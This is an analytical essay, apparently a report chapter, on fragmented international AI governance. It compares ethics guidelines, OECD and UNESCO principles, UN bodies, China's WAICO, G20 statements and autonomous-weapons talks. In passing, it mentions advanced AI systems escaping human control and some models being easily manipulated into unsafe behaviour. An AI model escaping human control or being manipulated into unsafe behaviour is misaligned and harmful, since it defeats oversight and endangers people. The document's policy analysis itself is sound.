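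This agreement is mostly among organisations in rich countries. None of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied was issued by a country in Africa or South America. The larger sample studied by Corrêa and colleagues had one from Africa and seven from Latin America, compared with 58 from the United States. They attribute this imbalance partly to the languages they could read and partly to their search for documents labelled as guidelines. Many African countries had dealt with some of the same problems in data protection laws, which the search did not cover.

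The coding also makes the documents look more alike than they are. Corrêa and colleagues merged related principles to keep the list short, and one of their headings covers freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty. A document that supports a person's right to make her own decisions therefore counts as agreeing with one that recommends the state rely less on foreign technology.

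National AI strategies follow a similar pattern. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and found that 95 had a national AI strategy. They coded 74 strategies that were publicly available in English, counting updated versions separately. Of these, 71 promised support for AI research and 68 endorsed the ethical use of AI. Only 23 included human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 included plans to focus on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence" because governments adopt the same general language but differ on how to act on it.

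The low figure doesn't prove neglect, because a strategy that doesn't mention human rights may come from a country whose constitution protects them well. It doesn't prove conflict either. All these studies recorded whether a subject was present or absent, and a document that leaves out privacy doesn't contradict one that includes it. To find a conflict, a researcher has to compare the documents' instructions.

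Jobin and colleagues found recommendations in AI ethics guidelines that were hard to reconcile. Developers were supposed to use larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but also to give people more control over their data, which could leave the datasets smaller and less varied. Such differences appeared within individual guidelines as well as between them, so merging all the documents into one would leave developers with the same problem.

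### The same words with different meanings

Jobin and colleagues found that although the documents shared a vocabulary, they differed on what a principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Depending on the document, fairness could mean removing bias from data and software, a right to challenge a decision, or equal access to AI and its benefits. Companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about bias or fairness in general.

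Documents also differed on what transparency, the most popular principle, required. The disclosures they asked of developers ranged from source code to investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, which let an outsider check a system, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

Two government documents show how differently privacy can be understood. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards said that AI could obtain more information about people than they had agreed to share, according to Corrêa and colleagues, who take the example from Fjeld and colleagues. An Indian discussion paper argued that the public had to understand the technology well enough to give meaningful consent. A reviewer who only checks whether a document discusses privacy would count both.

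The meaning of "safety" also varies. GPD's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), a survey of more than 50 international initiatives, notes that at Britain's AI Safety Summit the word referred to the risk that advanced systems might escape human control. The Partnership on AI, a body set up by large technology companies, campaign groups and academics, used it to cover harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and surveillance.

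Even a precise measure of fairness can leave the main disagreement unresolved. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that wrongly matches one innocent person in every 1,000 scans, and that this error rate is the same for two ethnic groups of equal size. If fairness means equal error rates, the system is fair. But suppose the police also put most of their cameras where the first group lives, and so scan its members 10,000 times a week and the second group's members 1,000 times. Each week the system will wrongly flag about ten people from the first group and one from the second. Someone who thinks fairness means sharing the burden of mistakes equally will call this unfair, and someone who objects to the surveillance itself will want the cameras removed, however accurate the system is.

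### Facial recognition in the EU and China

All G20 members, including the EU and China, endorse fairness as an AI principle. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) uses facial recognition to show that this endorsement commits them to little. According to the paper, the EU implements the principle by banning such technologies, while China allows software that recognises people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

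The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, generally forbids the police to use live facial recognition to identify people in public places. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A member state must pass a law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The police may also run facial recognition on recorded footage, under less strict conditions. The Act also bans systems that use a person's face or other biometric data to infer race, religion or political opinions, with a limited exception for police sorting images they have lawfully obtained.

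China also regulates facial recognition. Under rules in force since June 2025, an organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need to use it, and may not make it the only way to verify identity if another method would work. The rules ban facial recognition cameras in hotel rooms, public toilets and other private spaces. In public places, the equipment must be necessary for public security and marked with signs.

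The EU and Chinese rules are fairly close on what a shop or hotel may do, since EU data protection law also makes it hard for a business to scan customers' faces without their consent. The main difference is that European law forbids live facial identification by the police, with exceptions, while the Chinese rules allow the cameras for public security.

This is a large difference for the people being watched, but the rules don't conflict in the sense that complying with one means breaking the other. China permits some systems that the EU bans, and a supplier can sell them to the Chinese police without offering them in Europe. Having many sets of principles didn't cause the difference either. Both sides had endorsed the G20's single text on fairness, which was loose enough for each to keep its own policy.

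### How the OECD's wording spread

Under the OECD's principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), be transparent, be safe and secure, and have someone accountable for it. Other bodies used the principles after the G20 did. GPD notes that in 2023 the G7 countries reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD's recommendation while preparing a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

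The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more effect on law. Many early documents didn't define AI. Only 111 of the 200 reviewed by Corrêa and colleagues did, and the choice of definition can matter a good deal. For instance, a law that covers only systems that learn misses software that makes automatic decisions by following rules a programmer wrote.

The OECD's current definition of an AI system, from November 2023, covers machine-based systems that work out from the input they receive how to produce a result that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The result might be a forecast, a text or picture, a recommendation or a decision. A system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

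The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of techniques. The final Act dropped the list and followed the OECD's wording closely. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, used almost the same definition in its 2024 convention on AI. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had already adopted most of the OECD's original 2019 definition.

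Separate lawmakers settled on a common definition of AI without a central body to impose it. This saves companies some work, because a system that counts as AI under one of these laws will usually count under the others. But the definition only determines which systems a law covers, so two laws that share it can still impose very different requirements on the same system.

Regulators can also interpret the same definition differently. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that exclude some simple forms of data processing and prediction from the AI Act, but other authorities don't have to make the same exclusions. China has needed a general definition less because it has mostly written separate rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI.

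### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's text comes closest to a single set of AI principles for the whole world. It contains ten principles and a long list of policies for governments, and all of UNESCO's members at the time adopted it. The United States was not a member then, having left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

Carrying out the recommendation has been harder than adopting it. Fewer than a quarter of the member states had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools by March 2023, according to figures Roberts and colleagues cite. The number has probably risen since, but it is a rough measure, because a country can follow the recommendation without UNESCO's help, or go through an assessment with UNESCO and change nothing afterwards. Roberts and colleagues point out that states face no consequences for doing nothing,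 since the text isn't binding.

This matters for the case for centralisation because nearly all the world's governments agreed on one text in one organisation, but many of them did little to implement it in the first year and a half. To get a different result, the organisation would have needed some power over its members, or money and staff to help them.

A few initiatives, such as the Council of Europe's convention, start from human rights law, while others, including UNESCO's, start from ethics. GPD also thinks that ethical principles, though useful as a supplement to human rights law, could weaken it if governments treat them as a substitute. A government criticized for its surveillance could then point to its ethics policy and avoid the question of whether it is violating a treaty.

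The national strategies fit this concern, since 68 of the 74 endorse ethical AI and only 23 set human rights goals. But Faveri and Bhasin didn't investigate whether the governments that wrote about ethics would otherwise have written about human rights. UNESCO's recommendation also names respect for human rights as one of its basic values, so it would be awkward to cite against them.

### Can documents fit together without becoming alike?

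Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft published jointly with Microsoft, proposes a "stack" and a "map" for keeping track of these documents. The stack sorts them by how abstract they are, from international declarations at the top, through legislation, to technical standards at the bottom. The map adds each document's subject, so a reader can see, for example, that there are many laws on transparency but few standards for carrying them out.

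The last tool traces the links between documents. An "anchor" is a text that others build on, and a "hook" is a text that connects an anchor to another subject or another level of the stack. The OECD's principles are an anchor when a national law takes its aims from them and a technical standard then explains how to meet the law. Some documents, such as the G7's reporting framework for AI companies, are an anchor for one purpose and a hook for another.

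*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises the draft's main argument that well-connected documents can form a coherent system without converging on the same rules. It also reports on an April 2026 discussion of the draft, in which participants broadly agreed that the number of documents wasn't a problem in itself. They thought most of the divergence was over language and infrastructure, with less disagreement about goals, and considered the OECD's principles and definition among the closest things to a universal anchor.

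They did see a drawback, however. Organisations have to spend effort reconciling different terms, definitions and scopes instead of improving their systems, and some participants thought this was hardest on small organisations and public bodies. One proposed solution was to publish item-by-item comparisons of a national framework with an international standard and the G7's code, so that a company following one could see that it had already done most of what the others require. Participants were wary of full harmonisation because it could reduce everyone to the lowest common denominator, which is also what supporters of a central body expect from forum shopping.

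The people who made this argument had reasons to favour it. Large technology companies helped found the Partnership on AI, and new rules would bind Microsoft, among other companies. The forum that held the discussion had already argued in 2025 for expanding a distributed system of governance instead of consolidating it. Roberts and colleagues recount that the campaign group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020 because it thought the organisation had failed to change its member companies' attitudes.

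The argument is convincing where documents cover different parts of the same task. A declaration, a law and a testing standard don't need to resemble each other, and a company benefits if the standard uses the law's terms. The argument is less convincing where governments want different things. European and Chinese rules on facial recognition could both be linked to the G20's principle of fairness. A chart of anchors and hooks would show that connection, but not that the rules give people different protection from the police.

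Roberts and colleagues are more critical of the same documents. They think separate efforts have led to "detrimental fragmentation" in AI principles and that coordination would have helped, and they cite the study by Jobin and colleagues as support. That study found large differences in interpretation, but also growing agreement on five principles. It didn't measure whether having 84 documents instead of one caused harm.

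### If the principles are vague, what is there to shop for?

The documents may agree only because they are vague. Roberts and colleagues argue that high-level principles like the G20's can accommodate different ideological positions. If so, a company has little reason to look for a lenient set of principles, because it could sign the most demanding one without changing its products.

Floridi drew the opposite conclusion, that loose and repetitive wording makes ethics shopping possible. The two views are easier to reconcile if companies are choosing between interpretations of the same principle. A company that sells facial recognition software can endorse fairness, define it as equal error rates and pass its own test. Even with a single list of principles, preventing this would take a more precise text, or a court or regulator with the authority to decide what the text means.

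There is little direct evidence that companies shop for principles in this way. Their documents do lean towards technical solutions and say less about discrimination, which could mean that they chose convenient principles, but engineers also tend to recommend what they know how to do. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what each company did before it adopted its principles and whether that changed afterwards, but the reviews compared only texts. Many organisations also had no need to shop, because they wrote their own rules. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, 24 were addressed to the issuing organisation's own members, employees or similar groups.

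Vagueness can't fully explain why governments accepted common AI principles and definitions, because the OECD's definition of AI is fairly precise and legislatures still used it in binding laws. Like the vague principles, the definition is easy for governments to accept. It doesn't prohibit anything, and each legislature can still decide what to require of the systems the definition covers.

Governments will even accept a specific and demanding provision if nobody can enforce it. UNESCO's recommendation says AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and China was among the states that adopted it.

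## Rival international bodies for AI, from 2018 to 2026

The international bodies that governments support or oppose are better evidence of what they want than the principles they endorse. Endorsing a list of principles takes almost no money or effort, but an international body takes members, money and years of talks. Since 2018, governments have proposed, cut back, merged, opposed and founded several bodies that deal with AI in general. They may have done so to get weaker rules, gain influence, or get a seat they had been denied elsewhere.

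### The French and Canadian panel

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists assess the research on climate change, and governments use their reports in negotiations. The new panel would have given governments a shared account of what researchers knew about AI and its effects, without writing rules.

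Canada and France took the plan to the other members of the G7 (Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States). Only the United States refused to support it, arguing that too much emphasis on regulation would hamper innovation. Over the next year the plan became the Global Partnership on AI, and in May 2020 the United States agreed to join. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that his side had worked hard to make clear that the Partnership would not set standards or make policy. He also presented it as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

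This resembles the best outcome in the invented example of venues A and B, where a state stays out, or threatens to, until the others soften their position. The others gave up little here, since a panel modelled on the IPCC had no regulatory powers to lose. But international bodies sometimes take on more than their founders planned, and the American condition made that less likely. The United States also got a seat in a group that would otherwise have started without it. So it wanted both lighter governance and influence, and Kratsios's remarks about China suggest that influence had become more urgent by 2020.

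The Partnership had its secretariat at the OECD from the start. In July 2024 its members agreed to merge it with the OECD's own AI work under the Partnership's name.

| | Panel, as announced in 2018 | Partnership, at its launch in 2020 | Partnership, after the 2024 merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess research on AI for governments | Applied projects by expert groups on responsible AI, data, jobs and innovation | The same projects, in one programme with the OECD's policy work |
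| Home | Not settled | Secretariat at the OECD, expert centres in Montreal and Paris | The OECD |
| Members | Canada and France, with others invited | 15, rising to 29 before the merger | 44 |
| Power to bind members | None | None | None |

Each step added members and took the group further from the original idea of an independent scientific panel. It also tied membership to the OECD's AI principles, which refer to human rights and democratic values. China had endorsed the G20's version of those principles but had not signed up to the OECD's text, and it never joined the Partnership.

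None of the three arrangements contained obligations, so nobody escaped one through these moves. The merger fits Gehring and Faude's account of how international bodies resolve their overlap. The Partnership and the OECD had been running separate networks of AI experts, funded largely by the same governments, and the Partnership, the smaller body, joined the OECD within four years.

### Seven countries in every initiative, 118 in none

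By 2023 much of the world still had no part in these arrangements. That October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its report, published in September 2024, looked at a sample of major AI initiatives outside the UN. The body's two co-chairs wrote in *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, published by The Strategist, that seven countries had taken part in every initiative and 118, mostly in the Global South, in none.

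The seven countries that took part in every initiative were the members of the G7. Other countries could hardly have done so, because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers, so that figure mainly reflects how the advisory body chose its sample. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none is more informative, because the sample also covered the OECD and G20 principles and the safety summits in Britain and South Korea, and a country could have taken part in any of these without belonging to the G7. If we count the UN's 193 members, the other 68 took part in some initiatives but not all.

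Later accounts have overstated what this figure shows. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) quotes the World Economic Forum as writing that 118 countries belong to no "significant international AI governance initiative". But the advisory body had left the UN's own work out of its count, and nearly every government had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The 118 countries had a vote in UNESCO but no place in the smaller groups where rich countries discussed the most advanced AI systems.

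The advisory body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network to train people in developing countries, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office reporting to the Secretary-General. The office, which would have linked existing initiatives without replacing them, was close to the coordinating committee that Wallach and Marchant had suggested in 2018.

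Several governments that already had seats in other international AI bodies resisted the UN's proposals. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, described the dispute in a 2024 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. UN negotiators had put the main AI proposals into a draft of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital cooperation, and circulated it under the "silence procedure", in which a text goes through unless a government objects by a deadline. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand objected, partly because of the sections on AI.

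Alexander shared their objections. She argued that the UN's headquarters worked less openly than specialised bodies such as UNESCO or the International Telecommunication Union, and that authoritarian governments had long wanted the UN to control the internet. Her arguments concerned who would have influence in New York, and she didn't claim that UN rules would be too strict or too lenient. She wanted some of the work to stay with UN agencies, so the choice was not simply between the UN and rich countries' clubs.

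### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In September 2024, governments approved the Compact, which committed them to creating the scientific panel and the dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details. The General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 by consensus, meaning that no government called for a vote.

The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The panel publishes a yearly report on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, but it doesn't draft rules. It is very close to what France and Canada proposed in 2018, and AEI notes that both critics and supporters have called it an IPCC for AI. The main difference is that the panel answers to all UN members instead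 of a group around the G7.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the safety of AI systems, the needs of developing countries and ways to make national rules work together. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* calls the text that set it up a "minimum common denominator". Western governments, which had objected in 2024, mostly supported it in 2025. By then the number of proposals had fallen from seven to two, and the draft's two policy meetings a year had been reduced to one. These cuts may explain why the governments changed their position, though CSIS also mentions their reputations and their hope of steering the Dialogue towards responsible innovation.

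On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He was by then director of the White House science office, and five years earlier he had brought the United States into the Global Partnership. According to CSIS, the United States was the only country to object. The administration argued that international bodies tended to favour burdensome regulation, promoted values that Americans didn't share, and were increasingly open to Chinese influence. It preferred to spread American standards by exporting American chips, models and software.

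Both bodies started work in 2026 anyway. Guterres picked the 40 panel members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The General Assembly approved his list on 12 February by a large majority, with the United States "strongly objecting", according to the LexisNexis news report *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July.

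Neither body could have imposed rules on the United States. AEI points out that the UN can't enforce its members' agreements on AI, and that a large AI power can make an agreement meaningless by staying away. But the American objections were about regulation that might come later, and a government that expects a discussion to lead to rules has a reason to oppose the discussion. The United States didn't need a more lenient venue, because it could refuse to take part.

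The American companies Microsoft and Meta both spoke at the launch of the Dialogue, which the United States didn't attend. Microsoft's president called for investment in poorer countries' infrastructure, while Meta's representative praised the White House's AI plan and recommended it to other governments. Companies can therefore work in a venue that their own government rejects, and can use it for different purposes.

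### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China supported the UN's plans and also started its own body. In July 2025, a month before the General Assembly's resolution, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had publicly committed to joining before then.

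Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to train people, support open-source software, help members align their rules and technical standards, and match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it. Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no conditions on a state's laws or how it treats its citizens. A member can leave with a year's notice.

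A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. The table shows the fewest votes that could pass a decision if only the minimum number of members attend and all of them vote.

| Number of members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at that meeting |
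|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three, but these should be rounded up to 14 and two, since two-thirds of 20 members present is more than 13 and two-thirds of two is more than one. With three members, one vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained.

China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 members attended, it would need 12 others to vote with it to block a decision. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting WAICO and from the AI products and training it can offer other members. Members pay according to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. WAICO can also take contributions from companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the money doesn't distort its purposes, so an AI company could help fund a body that discusses how to govern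 AI.

It is less clear whether WAICO can make law. Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty and that the UN would find them hard to ignore. But the functions he lists are coordinating rules, building consensus and sharing good practice, and none of these obviously lets the Council order a member to change its laws. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China became the first to do so in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). By then, 38 countries had signed it.

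### Who joined WAICO

Most of WAICO's members are in Asia and Africa. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and five others joined in the weeks after the ceremony.

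SESEC also reports a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that share. No EU country has joined, and neither has the United States or India.

Most of these countries had been outside the groups that the UN advisory body sampled, so WAICO gave them representation they had lacked. Laos and Lesotho, for example, had no seat in the OECD, the G7, the G20 or the safety summits, but in Shanghai they became founding members with the same vote as China. A lack of representation doesn't explain why China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa joined, because they had seats in the G20 when it endorsed its AI principles. China also attended the 2023 safety summit in Britain.

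Brazil, Senegal and Serbia already belonged to the Global Partnership on AI when they joined WAICO, and Serbia had recently chaired it. They were not choosing between rival camps, and can now compare what each body offers from the inside. The Partnership expects its members to support the OECD's principles on human rights and democratic values, while WAICO asks for no such commitment. A government that rejects those values would find WAICO easier to join, but that can't have been what attracted these three countries, because they had already accepted them.

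### How Beijing, smaller states and Washington describe it

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. If WAICO's other 37 members got all the training places, each would have about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry, but it won't close the skills gap between these countries and China.

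Chinese officials also say WAICO supports the UN. The agreement commits it to work towards convergence with the UN's process, and Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. But WAICO isn't a UN agency, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be true if China uses WAICO to prepare for the UN process.

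Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, predicted this two months before the signing. He expected China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN, where China already co-chairs a group with Zambia on AI training and infrastructure. WAICO's 38 members have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, too few to pass or block a resolution, so China would need support from many other developing countries. Basu doubted that they would adopt China's state-centred view of AI wholesale, because they also saw value in human rights safeguards.

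Smaller states talk more about access and fairness. Kazakhstan's president said WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI. Six members of the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, signed the agreement. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC welcomed a platform that would take account of countries still building their digital capacity as well as the most advanced ones. Neither the president nor the RCC called for lighter rules in these statements, but a government that wanted them would have little reason to say so at a signing ceremony.

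Independent experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is building parallel institutions to make its approach to technology seem normal. He thinks "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state decides how to run its own digital space, in practice shields state control of information from human rights law. If he is right, WAICO does offer governments a more lenient forum, though the leniency applies more to how states treat their citizens than to how companies use AI.

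To Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, WAICO looks like a way to bring together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it is a mistake to treat it mainly as a body that sets norms. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through the software and infrastructure that members adopt than through documents, which would give China influence without any vote in the Council. She also points out that some Chinese models have been easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than Western ones, so WAICO could improve safety if it encouraged better testing.

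The two accounts are compatible, because training programmes and cheap models can make members more willing to support China's positions. More evidence currently supports Blablová's account. WAICO's concrete commitments concern training and technology, and it hasn't yet adopted any rules to compare with the OECD's or UNESCO's.

Washington has mostly avoided naming WAICO in official statements. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, an American declaration on AI, against "duplicative initiatives". The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* quotes the draft's argument that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated and had not been sent when the article appeared. It mentioned neither China nor WAICO, although The Next Web had little doubt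 about whom it was aimed at.

The letter was meant to protect Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 and leads. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, describes its purpose as building trusted supply networks for chips, minerals, energy and data centres. Pax Silica competes with WAICO as a source of technology, but it doesn't write rules for AI systems, so it can't replace WAICO's work on governance or the UN's Dialogue. Li proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica existed, so the original proposal can't have been a response to it, although IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* suggests that WAICO was. The rivalry may still have influenced who signed in 2026.

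As long as the two powers compete for partners, a country that works with both can expect better offers from each. The American letter would have asked countries to give up this advantage, which several of them had just gained. Braithwaite and Drahos described playing bodies off against each other as something powerful states do, but smaller states can do it here because both powers want their support.

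### The G20 statement and two calls for a common framework

The United States still worked through the G20, whose presidency it held in 2026. On 2 September the group's innovation ministers agreed on a statement about emerging technologies. Ministers or officials from China, the EU, India, Japan and Britain took part. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says they supported "pro-innovation policy" and workforce development, among other things, and presents the statement as the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO.

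This is the nearest thing since 2020 to forum shopping for lighter governance. The United States had rejected the UN's process because it feared burdensome regulation, and then, in a forum where it set the agenda, it obtained a text that stressed innovation. As host, it also had influence through its control over invitations. In late 2025 it had announced that it would not invite South Africa, a G20 member that also signed the WAICO agreement, to the 2026 G20.

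However, the statement didn't replace anything stricter. The UN's panel and Dialogue continued, and China signed a G20 text less than seven weeks after founding its own organisation. China's agreement suggests that it gave up nothing by accepting the wording. The article's account of a contest between two camps also looks too simple, since one supposed rival endorsed the other's answer.

In November the pressure came from those who wanted more governance. On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His proposal goes well beyond the 2025 resolution, which gives the UN a body that writes reports and a yearly discussion but nobody to check what governments or companies do. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security,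 without the United States or China.

A week after Guterres, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The United States had chosen the same forum three months earlier, for nearly the opposite purpose. The G20 usually works by consensus, and the country holding the presidency can set the agenda but can't make members agree. A British text on independent checks would need American and Chinese support, unless Britain settled for a smaller group.

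Burnham could have looked for that smaller group from the start and probably got a stricter text. He chose the G20 instead, giving up some strictness in the hope of including the countries where companies build the most advanced AI. States that switch forums in search of strict rules face the same choice, and the Paris Call shows the result of putting strictness first.

Britain's move may also have been meant to quiet critics at home. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. But agreeing on principles first can also make sense, because a British law that clashed with later international rules would have to change. If the G20 talks fail, whether Britain introduces a bill will be better evidence of its motives than anything Burnham has said so far.

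### Can a state look for leniency among bodies that bind nobody?

None of these bodies can force a government to regulate an AI company. A state that dislikes a body's recommendations can ignore them, stay away, or sign and do nothing. Any of these is easier than setting up a rival body or persuading dozens of governments to move to another one, so a state that only wanted to avoid obligations would have little reason to forum-shop.

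In the patent case, the prospect of enforceable rules made a change of venue worth years of effort. Soft-law bodies offer less, but joining an undemanding one still gives a government an easy answer to critics, as Pratt's theory implies. A body's texts can also become law later, as the OECD's definition of AI did. A government that expects this has a reason to keep unwelcome wording out while the text is still voluntary, which is easier to do as a member.

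Two further effects don't depend on anyone obeying a body's texts. The first is that a new body can draw diplomats and experts, whose time is limited, away from an older one. AEI worries that scientists from poorer countries may already be too stretched to serve on the UN panel, and WAICO will now need some of the same people. The second is that states can limit what a body might become. The United States made it a condition of joining the Global Partnership that the body wouldn't make policy, before anyone had proposed any policy for it.

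These are reasons to shape a body or to keep it weak. They fit what the United States did in 2020 and 2025 better than the usual account, in which a state leaves a strict venue for a lenient one. That account also fits China poorly, since China stayed in the UN and the G20 while gaining influence through a third body. Most of WAICO's other members were probably attracted by access to technology and a vote.

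It is harder to say whether the rules ended up weaker as a result. Without American opposition, the UN's bodies might have had more money and a broader mandate. But that opposition would have been just as strong if the UN's process had been the only one, and the consensus of 2025 shows how little even the other governments would accept.

Governments excluded military AI from the UN's Global Dialogue, and WAICO's agreement limits the organisation to civilian uses. CSIS thinks states prefer to discuss weapons in separate security forums, where they had been arguing about autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

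## Autonomous weapons: moving talks between two UN forums

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person deciding on that attack. Since 2014 governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Any member can block a decision there. Since 2023 governments have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can outvote opponents. Cihon and colleagues used campaigners' threat to leave the CCW as their example of forum shopping that might speed up progress. Enough time has now passed to check whether it did.

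### How the weapons convention works

The CCW itself contains few rules about weapons. Its members negotiate separate protocols, and each country must accept at least two of its choice. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left after a war. The newest dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold's detailed reports from Geneva appear in a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules.

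The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, a long-standing practice that lets any member block a proposal, whether on substance or procedure. In November 2026, Russia held up a week-long conference on its first day by refusing to accept the agenda.

The rule lets a country veto even a protocol it would never have to join. A government that wants no limits on its use of these weapons still has reasons to veto one, because a protocol would make the weapons harder to defend in public, to sell, and to use alongside allies that had accepted it.

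A formal group of government experts on autonomous weapons first met in 2017. By 2019 it had produced eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed that November. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and countries should review new weapons for legality. The experts had not agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon or whether such weapons required new law. One of the principles described the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, so anyone who wanted to keep the talks there could cite it.

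### What happened with landmines

The campaigners had a precedent for moving talks out of the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their protocol on mines but didn't ban mines that target people. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, but the others refused and it withdrew. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

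The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined the treaty, but it still had a large effect. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them almost stopped. The United States largely gave up using mines, although it agreed to send some to Ukraine in 2024. But Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

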